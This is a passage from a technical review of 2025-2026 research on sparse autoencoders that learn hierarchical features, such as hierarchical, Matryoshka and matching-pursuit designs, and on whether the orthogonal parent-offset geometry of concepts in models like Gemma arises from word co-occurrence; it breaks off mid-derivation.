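A flat dictionary has a higher loss when it uses one column for "animal" and one for each child's offset than when it uses one column per child. In 2025 several groups therefore changed the architecture or the loss so that a dictionary could keep its parent features as it grew. Their autoencoders also test the geometry, because if a language model represents "mammal" as "animal" plus an offset, a dictionary with that structure should reconstruct activation vectors as well as a flat one does, with less feature splitting.

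### A small dictionary for every parent

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, by Mark Muchane, Sean Richardson, Kiho Park and Victor Veitch, presents a hierarchical SAE based on the 2024 theorem, which Park and Veitch had both worked on. The SAE starts from an ordinary TopK dictionary of parent latents. Each parent latent also has its own small dictionary, which the autoencoder uses only when that parent is active. A latent for "dog" could have sublatents for corgis and greyhounds, so the vector for a corgi would be the dog column plus a correction.

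The autoencoder processes an activation vector *x* as follows:

1. The encoder computes an activation for every parent latent and keeps the 32 largest.
2. Each active parent *j* contributes its column *d_j* times its activation *z_j*.
3. For each active parent, a matrix *V_j* reduces *x* to a vector of only 4 or 8 numbers.
4. The parent's own dictionary *S_j*, with 16 or 64 sublatents, encodes this short vector, keeps the single strongest sublatent and decodes the result.
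5. A matrix *U_j* maps the result back to the full space, where it is added to the parent's contribution.

With *K* for the set of active parents, the reconstruction is

$$\hat x=\sum_{j\in K}\Big(z_j d_j+U_j\,S_j(V_j x)\Big)$$

The limit of one sublatent per parent reflects the 2024 picture of sibling concepts as the corners of a polytope.

The loss is the squared error of the full reconstruction plus 0.1 times the squared error of the parents' contribution alone. Without the second term, parent latents could end up only turning their sublatents on and off. A further penalty pushes each parent's encoder direction to be orthogonal to the columns of the other parents. The design enforces nesting, but no term constrains the angle between a parent's column and those of its own sublatents. In trials on Gemma's unembedding vectors, removing the orthogonality penalty made no visible difference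 to the hierarchy, but the team kept it because it reduced the number of latents that never fire.

Muchane and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 1 billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles in many languages. One autoencoder had 16,384 parents, each with a small dictionary of 16 sublatents, for a total of more than 250,000 sublatents. The sublatents add little computation because only 32 of the small dictionaries run at a time. Each activation vector has 2,304 dimensions, so encoding the parents takes about 38 million multiplications per token, while the active small dictionaries take about 0.6 million.

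The hierarchical SAE reconstructed better than a flat TopK autoencoder, both in the share of variance explained and in how well Gemma predicted text from the reconstructed vectors. With 64 sublatents per parent, it matched a flat autoencoder that required four times the compute. (The paper gives the size of that flat autoencoder as 32 latents, presumably a slip for 32,000.)

This comparison somewhat favors the hierarchical design, because 32 parents with one sublatent each make up to 64 active units, against 32 in the flat autoencoder. But the choice of sublatent is much more constrained, since choosing one of 16 sublatents takes 4 bits of information, whereas choosing one of 16,384 latents takes 14. If the fine distinctions in the activation vectors were unrelated to which parent was active, most sublatents would be useless most of the time, so the gain is evidence for nesting. The strength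 of that evidence is unclear, because small local dictionaries would reduce the error somewhat even on random vectors. The paper lacks a control for this effect, which could be measured by training the same design on random vectors with Gemma's covariance.

On the first-letter test, the hierarchical SAE had a lower absorption rate than the flat one, and its rate rose more slowly with width. The increase is consistent with the loss, which splitting at the top level still lowers when extra latents are available. In the three-child example, one parent latent with three sublatents reconstructs every animal exactly, but the parent's column alone leaves an error of 1, which adds 0.1 to the loss. Three parent latents, one for each child, would avoid that error.

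The team also looked for duplicate latents across languages, such as one for a French period and another for an English period. They translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token. On average, the English and French versions of a passage shared 3.8 of the eight in the hierarchical SAE and 3.1 in the flat one. The increase was similar for the other language pairs.

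The sublatents are often interpretable, but they form a looser hierarchy than WordNet's. A parent latent for question words has sublatents for "what", "where" and "who", which are all question words. But a parent for marriage has sublatents for engagement and divorce, and a parent for the Bay Area has one for Stanford. These sublatents represent things related to the parent's topic, not kinds of the parent, so the orthogonality theorem, which requires one set of words to lie inside another, does not cover them. When the team applied the design to unembedding vectors, most sublatents also stayed close to zero. For "Queen", the strongest parent latent had an activation of 0.53 and its sublatent about −0.001.

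Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Digging Deeper*, reused the gated small dictionaries in image classifiers, where they could check the results against known labels. On artificial kitchen scenes, the method found ingredients such as apples and, below them, variants such as red apples. The resulting classifier's average scores for recognising the two levels were 0.80 and 0.79, where chance is 0.5. These averages exclude discovered concepts that matched no label with a score above 0.7.

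### Nested prefixes of one dictionary

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, keep the flat architecture and change only the loss. Bart Bussmann, Noa Nabeshima and colleagues describe them in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. The latents stand in a fixed order, and several prefixes of the dictionary must each reconstruct the activation vector without help from later latents. If the prefixes have *m*₁ < *m*₂ < … < *m_n* latents, the main part of the loss is

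$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|x-\hat x_{m_i}\big\|^2$$

where the reconstruction *x̂* with index *m_i* uses only the first *m_i* latents.

The three-child example shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the first prefix contains a single latent with the parent's column. If that latent fires on every animal, the prefix has an error of 1 per animal token. If a later mammal latent absorbs the parent, the first latent no longer fires on mammals, and the prefix's error on them rises from 1 to 2. The full dictionary reconstructs mammals exactly in both cases, so an ordinary loss would not penalize the absorption. The extra error appears whenever the child has a component along the parent, so it does not require a right angle.

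Splitting can still happen within a prefix. If the first prefix had three latents, it could learn mammals, birds and fish and reach zero error with no latent for "animal". Prefix sizes therefore influence which concepts are split.

Bussmann and colleagues trained their main autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and five prefixes, the smallest of which had 2,048. The results at an average of 40 active latents per token were:

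| Measure | Flat BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train. Their reconstruction was slightly worse, as expected, because they keep general latents that the flat loss would have absorbed. As the number of latents grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, most quality measures held steady or improved for Matryoshka SAEs but often got worse for other designs.

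This comparison is among the best evidence on what causes splitting. Both autoencoders learned from the same activation vectors in the same order, so the geometry of the model's concepts was the same for both. Changing only the loss function removed about nine tenths of the absorption. The resulting dictionary also represents parents and children side by side with only slightly worse reconstruction, as one would expect if the model's vectors contain a common component for each parent. But such a component can exist at many angles to the offsets.

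### Latents chosen from what is left over

One design, in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), does start from orthogonality. The paper defines a dictionary as conditionally orthogonal if columns on different levels of a hierarchy are orthogonal, while columns on the same level need not be. It adapts this definition from the 2024 theorem, but the definition fits the theorem only if the lower-level columns are offsets from parent to child rather than whole child vectors. The definition also covers columns from unrelated branches, which the theorem's central claim does not.

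Their autoencoder uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm for sparse approximation. A standard encoder computes all activations in one step, but this one chooses latents one after another. It finds the column *d* with the largest dot product with the vector, subtracts the part of the vector that lies along *d*, and repeats the procedure on the remainder, called the residual. One step changes the residual *r* to

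$$r'=r-(d\cdot r)\,d$$

Since *d* has length 1, the new residual is orthogonal to *d*, and the next column has to fit that residual. The residual may not be orthogonal to earlier columns, because a later subtraction can bring some of their directions back, but the team found that residuals were nearly orthogonal to all of them in practice.

Each step lowers the squared error by (*d* · *r*)², so the error never rises as the encoder adds latents. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a companion paper, confirms that the error falls steadily in trained autoencoders. A user can therefore change the number of active latents after training, whereas an autoencoder trained with a fixed number often gets worse when that number changes.

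The team tested the method on artificial data from a tree of concepts with orthogonal levels, where they could control how much siblings overlapped. Matching pursuit recovered both the overlap between siblings and the separation between levels. Neither flat nor Matryoshka autoencoders recovered both. Matryoshka had recovered the parents and children correctly in Bussmann and colleagues' toy data, where the true directions barely overlapped. The test shows that matching pursuit can find orthogonal levels in data that have them, but it does not show whether language models have them.

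On a real model, an orthogonal residual is no evidence of an orthogonal offset, because subtracting a vector's projection always leaves a remainder at right angles. Suppose the parent is (1, 0) and the offset has length 1. If we subtract the part of the child that lies along the parent, we get:

| Angle between parent and offset | Child | Activation of parent latent | Length of remainder | Angle between parent and remainder |
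|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5 | 0.87 | 90° |
| 90° | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 90° |
| 120° | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.87 | 90° |

The columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct the child exactly in every row. Something similar happens in the hierarchical and Matryoshka designs, because both train the parent latents to approximate the vector as closely as possible on their own. The best approximation leaves an orthogonal remainder for the children to fit, whatever the angle in the model. A better fit under an imposed tree is therefore evidence that concepts nest, but much weaker evidence for right angles in the model.

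The activation of the parent latent is more informative. If the theorem holds, an "animal" latent should be about equally active on mammals, birds and fish. If the offsets were at different angles to the parent, its activation would vary from child to child, as it does between the rows of the table. Reconstruction and absorption scores do not show whether the activation varies, but anyone with a trained hierarchical or Matryoshka SAE could measure it.

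Matching pursuit also does little to keep parent latents active. If a dictionary contains both the parent's column and a column for mammals, a mammal vector in the three-child example has a dot product of 1 with the parent's column and 1.41 with the mammal column. The encoder picks the mammal column, which leaves no residual, so the parent latent never fires. Because the method picks the closest match, it tends to select columns for whole child vectors whenever they are available, although Costa and colleagues expected it to separate the levels of the hierarchy.

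*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) later compared several kinds of autoencoder with about 24,000 latents, trained on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, and its results fit this calculation. Matching pursuit, the only design built around right angles, reconstructed the activation vectors best but had the most trouble keeping its parent features. It did clearly worse than even the flat TopK design on splitting and absorption, so good reconstruction does not guarantee little splitting.

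### Parents that share a meaning with their children

Cao and colleagues made these measurements to evaluate their own design, in which each child latent has one assigned parent and can fire only when that parent does. They argue that two latents are not necessarily parent and child just because one fires only when the other does. One latent had no recognisable meaning but fired on about 20% of all tokens, so many specific latents fired only where it did. Another latent responded to expressions of time such as "today" and "morning" but was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent that responded to those two words appeared to be its child.

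They therefore added a condition on the columns. For each child they train a linear probe that distinguishes the tokens where the child fires from all others, and use the probe's direction *d*\* as the true direction of the child concept. With *d_p* and *d_c* for the columns of the parent and the child, the score of the pair is

$$\min\big(d^*\cdot d_c,\; d^*\cdot d_p\big)$$

A high score means both columns help reconstruct the child concept. The political latent failed because its concept was mostly unrelated to the column for time.

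The condition does not require the offset to be orthogonal to the parent. If the two are equally long and the child latent's column is the offset, the score rises as the angle between them shrinks, from 0.5 at 120 degrees to 0.71 at 90 degrees and 0.87 at 60 degrees. At 90 degrees, a column for the whole child also scores 0.71, because the parent's column sets the minimum, so the score does not distinguish an offset from a whole child.

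Tree SAE arranges its latents in two or four layers. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the first layer must reconstruct the vector by itself, then the first two layers together, and so on. During training, the autoencoder moves children that have not fired for 10 million tokens to parents that still leave a large error. Its dictionaries were about as good as Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption and reconstructed better. They also contained many more pairs in which both columns ranked among the five closest to the probe's direction. Tree SAE is designed to produce pairs much like these, so this advantage is less surprising than the better reconstruction. Siblings fired together less than 3% of the time on average, as one would expect of distinct children. Cao and colleagues report that many latents never fire and that some pairs in the tree still fail the condition on columns.

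They also used the tree to study the geometry of siblings. For a given parent, they plotted activation vectors on which its children fire in two dimensions, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. They drew the encoder directions of the child latents in the same plane. In two of their three examples, each direction pointed towards the matching cluster. In the third, latent 19497 pointed the opposite way. The team attributes most such failures to children that fire on the same tokens, or to a plane that does not separate them.

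The successful plots support the idea that siblings differ in a low-dimensional subspace, which the hierarchical SAE also assumes. They can't show the angle between parent and offset, because principal component analysis first subtracts the average of the vectors, which removes whatever the children share, including the parent. Three siblings in a triangle would produce the same plot however the triangle was tilted relative to the parent.

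### Seven requirements and a test on images

Each group had chosen its own measures of a good hierarchy. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, proposed a common set, drawing on older research on taxonomies:

| Requirement | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Each latent matches a concept that people can recognise |
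| Hierarchical abstractness | A child is more specific than its parent |
| Sibling similarity | Children of the same parent resemble one another |
| Activation implication | When a child fires, its parent fires too |
| Activation dominance | On average, the parent fires at least as strongly as the child |
| Frequent refinement | When a parent fires, at least one of its children usually does |
| Conditional correlation | Parent and child activations rise and fall together |

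They tested six kinds of autoencoder on vectors from images, so their results are only indirect evidence about language models. The vectors came from CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, from DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and from the image-processing part of Gemma-4 E2B. For most kinds, they had to infer the hierarchy from the activations, treating one latent as another's parent if it was nearly always active when the other was. They used 500,000 images to find these links and another 500,000 to evaluate them.

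The resulting hierarchies for CLIP were mostly shallow (averages over three training runs):

| Autoencoder | Latents in the hierarchy | Parents | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 3.7 |
| Fixed groups (EWG-SAE) | 974 | 168 | 2.7 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 99 | 3.0 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity limits | 3,341 | 1,372 | 5.7 |
| Hierarchical SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 2.0 |
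| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | – |

About a third of the flat autoencoder's latents had a place in the hierarchy, and its children were usually more specific than their parents and similar to their siblings. This does not contradict Dorrell's result that a parent and child cannot both appear in an optimal L1 dictionary, because that result applies only to strict nesting, and the team's threshold allowed exceptions to nesting. Matching pursuit produced no hierarchy on CLIP, because its latents rarely fire together with similar ones. On Gemma-4, it produced only one parent with its children.

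The hierarchical SAE did worst on meaning. Its children fired with their parents by design, but they were generally less specific than the parents or had no clear interpretation, and Grandien and colleagues conclude that the imposed hierarchy lacks semantic meaning. This is a strong reason not to infer a hierarchy from a gating rule. The experiment was not a replication of the work on Gemma, though. The image version had 361 parents, while the language version had many thousands. With so few parents, each covers more of the data and may have no coherent set of children.

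The Matryoshka design with nested sparsity limits, which is trained to reconstruct its input well from different numbers of active latents, produced the deepest hierarchies. In one, a latent for birds had a child for chickens, which in turn had children for roosters, hens and eggs. Another latent covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. These look different, but captions use the word "pool" for most of them, so the hierarchy reflects CLIP's training on language.

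All designs had trouble with soft absorption, the team's term for cases where the parent still fires but its activation falls as the child's rises, or shows little relation to it. Under the 2024 theory, a weak correlation would not be a fault. If every mammal contains the same amount of "animal", the parent's activation should stay constant while the child's varies, which gives a correlation near zero. The theory does not require activation dominance either, since an offset can be much longer than the parent, as it was for the word "short". A dictionary that reproduced the theory's geometry exactly could therefore fail two of the seven requirements. A parent activation that falls steadily as the child's rises would be a fault, because some of the parent's direction has moved into the child's column.

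The designs ranked in broadly the same order on all three image models, even though the models' vectors differ considerably. For example, the average similarity between two images is close to zero in DINOv2 and much higher in CLIP. Grandien and colleagues infer that the way an autoencoder is trained limits its hierarchy more than the vectors do, provided the vectors contain enough information.

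## The 2026 derivation of the geometry from word co-occurrence

All of these dictionary designs assume the model's geometry, and the 2024 theorem doesn't explain why training should produce it. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, by Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart, proposes an explanation. Words that are close together in WordNet also tend to appear close together in text. Nava and Wyart argue that a model that learns this pattern will arrange its word vectors by hierarchy, with offsets nearly at right angles to their parents. If so, models much simpler than a language model should have the same geometry, whether or not they use it.

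### How often related words appear together

Nava and Wyart counted word pairs in the English Wikipedia of November 2023. They deleted every word that is not a WordNet noun and counted two of the remaining words as a pair if they were at most 16 positions apart, giving closer pairs more weight. Let *P_ij* be the share of pairs that consist of words *i* and *j*, and *P_i* the overall share of word *i*. If words were scattered at random, *P_ij* would equal *P_i P_j*. The normalised co-occurrence measures the departure from this:

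$$M^\star_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

This co-occurrence measure is 0 for a word pair that occurs as often as chance predicts and 1 for a pair that occurs three times as often. It is −2 for a pair that never occurs, and it cannot exceed 2.

Distances in WordNet are easiest to define on a tree, so when a synset had several parents, the team kept only the one that placed it deepest in the hierarchy. They used 11,735 nouns that are single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, matched each to one synset, and attached each noun to its nearest remaining ancestor. The distance between two words is the number of links between them. For example, bird and fish are two links apart because both are children of animal.

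For each distance from 0 to 6, the team averaged the normalised co-occurrence over a sample of 5,000 pairs. The averages fell roughly exponentially, and the fitted curve was

$$f(d)=1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}$$

The last column of this table converts the fitted values back into frequencies:

| Distance | Fitted co-occurrence | Frequency relative to chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a word and itself) | 1.97 | 120 |
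| 1 | 0.57 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

The effect is thus strong for a parent and child, modest for siblings and almost absent for pairs three links apart. Individual pairs vary around these averages, which the theory does not model.

Close pairs also tend to share a more specific ancestor, which could have caused the decay by itself. Nava and Wyart therefore compared only pairs whose lowest common ancestor was at the same depth, and co-occurrence still fell with distance.

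### From word pairs to word vectors

Word2vec, an algorithm from 2013, learns vectors for words from nothing but which words appear near each other. It makes the dot product of two words' vectors large if they often appear together. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out which vectors it learns. They replaced the loss with a polynomial approximation, used one vector per word where word2vec has two, and chose weights that make every pair of words count equally. Training then minimises

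$$\big\|WW^{\top}-M^\star\big\|^2$$

where each row of *W* is the vector of one word. In other words, the dot products between word vectors should match the normalised co-occurrences as closely as possible.

The best *d*-dimensional word vectors use the *d* eigenvectors of *M*\* with the largest eigenvalues as their axes. An eigenvector assigns each word a number, and multiplying the eigenvector by *M*\* scales all of these numbers by the same factor, the eigenvalue. A word's coordinate on each axis is its number in that eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue, so words spread out most along the axes with the largest eigenvalues.

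On Wikipedia text, the simplified model came close to word2vec in what it learned and in its benchmark scores. But the formula depends on the choice of weights, and Karkada and colleagues do not know which vectors training would produce for general weights.

Nava and Wyart computed the vectors directly from the eigenvectors instead of training word2vec, and kept 2,048 eigenvectors to match the dimension of Gemma-2B. They dropped the real matrix's negative eigenvalues, because dot products between vectors in a single space cannot reproduce them. Co-occurrence still decayed with distance in the remaining matrix. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues, 2025) had similarly traced analogies such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" to co-occurrence.

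### The organism tree

Nava and Wyart's main illustration is a hierarchy of seven words. Organism is at the top, with the children plant and animal. The children of plant are flower and tree, and those of animal are bird and fish. If the normalised co-occurrence of every pair of words is exactly *f* of the distance between them, the four leading eigenvectors, or modes, are as follows, each scaled so that its largest entry is 1:

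| Mode | organism | plant | animal | flower | tree | bird | fish | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 3.47 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | −0.87 | −0.87 | 2.71 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1.80 |

The first mode has the same sign everywhere and varies only with depth. The paper describes it as approximately constant. The second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate flower from tree and bird from fish. The three modes not in the table contrast levels of the hierarchy, and their eigenvalues are 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06.

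These patterns follow from the symmetry of the tree. The fourth mode, for example, assigns 1 to bird, −1 to fish and 0 to every other word. Multiplying it by the matrix gives each word a sum of all seven words' values, each weighted by *f* of the distance between the two words. Every word other than bird and fish is equally far from both, so their contributions cancel and its value stays 0. Bird gets *f*(0) − *f*(2), or 1.80, and fish gets −1.80. The multiplication only scales the mode by 1.80, so the mode is an eigenvector, and it would be one for any function *f*.

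The argument for plants and animals is similar. Organism is equally far from both branches, so their contributions to its number cancel. Swapping the two branches doesn't change any distances, so numbers that are opposite on the two sides stay opposite after the multiplication. Only the 0.87, the size of the lowest level's numbers relative to those for plant and animal, depends on *f*.

Modes 3 and 4 have the same eigenvalue, so any mixture of them is also an eigenvector. The third eigenvector a computer returns may therefore separate both flower from tree and bird from fish.

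### Why broad splits have larger eigenvalues

If plant and animal were the only words on the two sides of the second mode, its eigenvalue would be *f*(0) − *f*(2) = 1.80, the same as for bird and fish. The words below them raise it to 2.71. Flower, for example, is one link from plant but three from animal, so it co-occurs more with its own side and strengthens the contrast between the two sides. In a tree with one more level, the top split has an eigenvalue of 3.36.

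The leading split modes run from coarse to fine in every regular tree, meaning one in which every word above the lowest level has the same number of children. Nava and Wyart proved this first for two children and then for any other fixed number. It holds because the matrix that governs a split in a small subtree is a corner of the matrix for the same kind of split in a taller one, and the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is never smaller than that of such a corner.

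They call the result hierarchical splitting geometry, where "splitting" means that successive axes divide a tree of words into smaller and smaller branches. The term does not refer to the splitting of latents in a sparse autoencoder, and the theory contains no sparsity penalty.

The model that Karkada and colleagues solved learns the modes one after another, starting with the largest eigenvalue, and the time for each is roughly inversely proportional to its eigenvalue. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, had found the same order in linear networks that learn the properties of things, such as that a canary can fly. These networks distinguish animals from plants before they distinguish birds from fish, because the first distinction accounts for more of the data. Unlike word2vec, which learns from plain text, they learn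 from lists of properties.

### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

To test the theory beyond one example, Nava and Wyart sampled 15-word subtrees of WordNet, each with a root and three further generations in which every parent has two children. Only 21 words in their hierarchy could serve as the root of such a tree. They sampled up to 5,000 trees per root and compared the dot products predicted for each tree with those of the word2vec vectors and of Gemma-2B's whitened unembedding vectors.

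Comparing single eigenvectors would be unreliable, because noise mixes modes with similar eigenvalues. In the seven-word tree, for instance, only 0.07 separates bird against fish from the next mode. The team therefore compared the spaces that the first *k* eigenvectors span. With *U_k* and *V_k* for the matrices of measured and predicted eigenvectors, the alignment is

$$g(k)=\frac1k\,\big\|U_k^{\top}V_k\big\|^2$$

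It equals 1 if the two spaces coincide and averages *k*/15 for a random space. Summing the excess over *k*/15 for *k* from 1 to 15 gives one number per tree, with a maximum of 7.

Both word2vec and Gemma scored well above a baseline that shuffled the vectors among all the words, and above a stricter one that kept the same 15 vectors in each tree and shuffled only their positions. The result did not depend on the exponential curve, since a power law gave similar alignment. Using trees with only two generations below the root made 144 roots available, and most of these trees also scored above the stricter baseline.

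Trees with the same root share many of their words, so the number of roots is a better guide to the amount of evidence than the number of trees. Beating the baselines also shows only that the vectors have some relation to the tree. A model that placed siblings near each other but had no broader structure should beat them to some extent. The organism tree is more direct evidence for the order of the splits, because the plant-animal split is the second mode in both word2vec and Gemma, but the team chose that tree as an illustration.

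The alignment with Gemma was similar without whitening. Park and colleagues had found that offsets were no longer orthogonal to parents in unwhitened coordinates, so the coarse-to-fine order can hold without that orthogonality.

### Nearly right angles without a language model

Nava and Wyart then measured the cosine between each parent's vector and its child's offset, as Park and colleagues had. They used both Gemma's vectors and artificial word vectors computed from the fitted curve alone. The artificial vectors contain no noise and no information about words except their distances in the tree. The cosines were close to zero for both kinds of vector, and far from zero when a random concept replaced the parent. In the artificial vectors, as in Gemma's, words left out of the estimate also scored higher on their concept than random words did, although the results varied more.

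The cosines were not exactly zero even in the artificial vectors. The seven-word tree shows why. Let the vector for each concept be the mean of the vectors of its words, so that "animal" is the mean of animal, bird and fish. The dot products follow from *f*:

| Pair of vectors | Cosine in the 2024 theory | Cosine in the seven-word tree |
|---|---|---|
| *animal* and *bird* − *fish* | 0 | 0 |
| *organism* and *animal* − *organism* | 0 | −0.02 |
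| *animal* and *bird* − *animal* | 0 | −0.04 |

The first cosine is exactly zero because bird and fish are equally far from every word that makes up "animal". Changing a bird into a fish therefore does not change the amount of "animal", as in the 2024 theory, but here the reason is the symmetry of the tree. A parent and its child have no such symmetry. The word "animal" is one link from both bird and fish, which are two links from each other, so "animal" is the most typical member of its own category. Bird is slightly less typical than the average member, which makes the angle 92.5 degrees.

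Park and colleagues treat small departures from 90 degrees as imperfections in an ideal arrangement. In the co-occurrence model, some of the departure is systematic, and more data would not remove it.

The two accounts differ more clearly in how words score on a concept. In the 2024 theory, a word's dot product with the animal vector, divided by the vector's squared length, is either 1 or 0, but with the fitted curve it is graded:

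| Word | 2024 theory | Seven-word tree |
|---|---|---|
| animal | 1 | 1.10 |
| bird, fish | 1 | 0.95 |
| organism | 0 | 0.32 |
| plant | 0 | 0.09 |
| flower, tree | 0 | 0.03 |

"Organism" is not a kind of animal, but it scores almost a third as high as an animal word because it is only one link away. Neither team's comparison with random vocabulary words would show this, since nearly all such words are far from any given category. A simple way to distinguish the accounts would be to measure how the names of parent concepts score on their children's vectors in Gemma. Plant words also score positively, which is consistent with the positive cosines Park and colleagues found between sibling concepts in Gemma. Their exact theory does not predict those cosines.

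### Whether hierarchy needs a mechanism of its own

Nava and Wyart conclude that the right angles in Gemma need not reflect any mechanism specific to hierarchy. The artificial vectors are good evidence for this limited claim because they pass Park and colleagues' test even though they were constructed without regard to controlling an output or keeping the odds of one animal against another constant. A near-zero cosine is therefore not evidence that a model has developed vectors for those purposes.

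The result is weaker support for the co-occurrence theory itself, because a modest similarity among the words on each list is enough to pass the test. The fitted curve makes nearby words similar, so the artificial vectors were almost certain to pass, and many other arrangements would pass too. The alignment of the eigenvectors is the more specific test.

Park and colleagues' theorem remains true of ideal vectors. It also covers how adding a concept's vector to the model's final state changes the next-token probabilities. The co-occurrence theory does not cover this, and word2vec has no such final state. Park and colleagues also calculated average effects, such as a shift from plants to animals that leaves the balance between mammals and reptiles unchanged. These effects could still follow from co-occurrence, but Nava and Wyart did not examine them.

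Their paper ends with the stronger claim that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". The experiments do not establish this for language models. Gemma's vectors match statistics from Wikipedia, but the team did not train a language model on text with altered statistics to see whether the geometry changed.

A related experiment on word embeddings suggests that such a test would need care. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) use the same method to explain why the vectors for the months form a circle. When they removed every sentence in which two months occur together, the vectors still formed a circle in embeddings of moderate dimension. Many other words vary with the season, and their co-occurrence with the months is enough to put the months in order. If hierarchies work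 the same way, deleting the sentences that mention both "bird" and "animal" would change little, because thousands of other words also distinguish animals from plants.

If text statistics produce the geometry, they might also make it correlate with feature splitting without one causing the other. Splitting depends on which concepts are active on the same token, and word vectors depend on which words appear within a few positions of each other. Both reflect how people write about animals. Concepts with a clean parent-and-offset geometry might then split more readily than others, even though the right angle between parent and offset doesn't cause the splitting.

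The theory also does not explain how a transformer learns. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) is the nearest counterpart for next-token prediction. It analyses a matrix that records which words can follow which contexts. In its small artificial dataset of sentences about organisms, the leading component again separated plants from animals, and the second separated mammals from other animals. But the analysis lets the vector for each context take any value, whereas a transformer has to compute it from the text. The results also assume at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, and Gemma-2B has far fewer dimensions than that.

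Real hierarchies are less regular than the proofs require. Most words in WordNet do not have the same number of children as their neighbours, and Nava and Wyart treat such trees as perturbed versions of regular ones. They also matched every word to a single synset, which leaves out the ambiguity of ordinary words. A language model can use context to identify the intended sense of a word, but a theory with one fixed vector per word cannot describe how the model places the different senses in the hierarchy.

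## Whether the geometry holds in the layers where dictionaries are trained

The right angles in Gemma were measured on whitened unembedding vectors, but researchers usually train sparse autoencoders on activation vectors from inside the model, such as those in layers 3, 12 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Park and colleagues' theorem covers only the last step of the computation, where the model takes the dot product of a final state with the unembedding vectors, so it doesn't show whether the geometry holds in these inner layers.

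The activation vector at the word "dog" carries information from the words before it, whereas the unembedding vector for "dog" is the same in every text. An autoencoder's reconstruction error is also measured in the model's own coordinates, without whitening. Whitening can greatly change the angle between a parent and an offset.

### How whitening changes an angle

Suppose that activation vectors have variance 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation. Let the parent be (3, 1) and the offset (3, −1). Their dot product is 8 and both have length √10, so their cosine is 0.8, an angle of 37 degrees. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 3, the standard deviation along that axis. The vectors become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal. In general, whitening with a covariance matrix Σ replaces the ordinary dot product of a parent *p* and an offset *o* with

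$$p^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}o$$

which here is 9/9 − 1/1 = 0.

Both descriptions of these vectors are correct, but an autoencoder's loss is computed in unwhitened coordinates. One latent for the whole child would need 29% less activation than separate latents for the parent and the offset in whitened coordinates, but only 5% less in unwhitened ones. The single latent still gives a lower loss, as it does at any angle above zero, but the advantage is much smaller.

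Whitening can also change the lengths of vectors without changing the angle between them. For example, a parent at (3, 0) and an offset at (0, 1) stay orthogonal, but the offset goes from a third of the parent's length to the same length as the parent.

### Averages over WordNet classes

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest measurements inside models in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*. They mainly tested whether independently trained models arrange the same things in the same way. They studied 44 models, including 25 that process images and 19 language models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, OLMo and Bloomz families.

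Their concepts are classes from ImageNet-22k, a large collection of labelled images, that also appear in a list of common words. WordNet supplied the parents, children and siblings. Each concept's vector is the average over the members of its class, and for language models the team also averaged over tokens. They reduced the vectors to a common number of dimensions, 500 in most experiments, and whitened them. Averaged over layers and WordNet pairs, the cosines were:

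| Pair of vectors | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| Child and parent | 0.72 |
| Offset and parent | about 0 |
| Offsets of two siblings | about −0.30 |

The pattern held at every layer. The team also plotted the cosine between the offset and the parent for each WordNet pair in Gemma-2B, Mistral-7B and two image models. All four distributions were symmetric around zero, and the image models' distributions were slightly narrower.

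In these results, the geometry of the 2024 theorem appears to extend through the whole network and to models that have never processed text, but much of this pattern may come from how the team built the vectors.

### What averaging produces by itself

The paper does not state whether a parent's members include the members of its children. If they do, set inclusion may contribute, as it did in the WordNet dispute, and with plain averages its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that the children's classes together make up the parent's class, and let *w_i* be the share of members that belong to child *i*. The parent's vector *p* is then the weighted average of the children's vectors *c_i*, and

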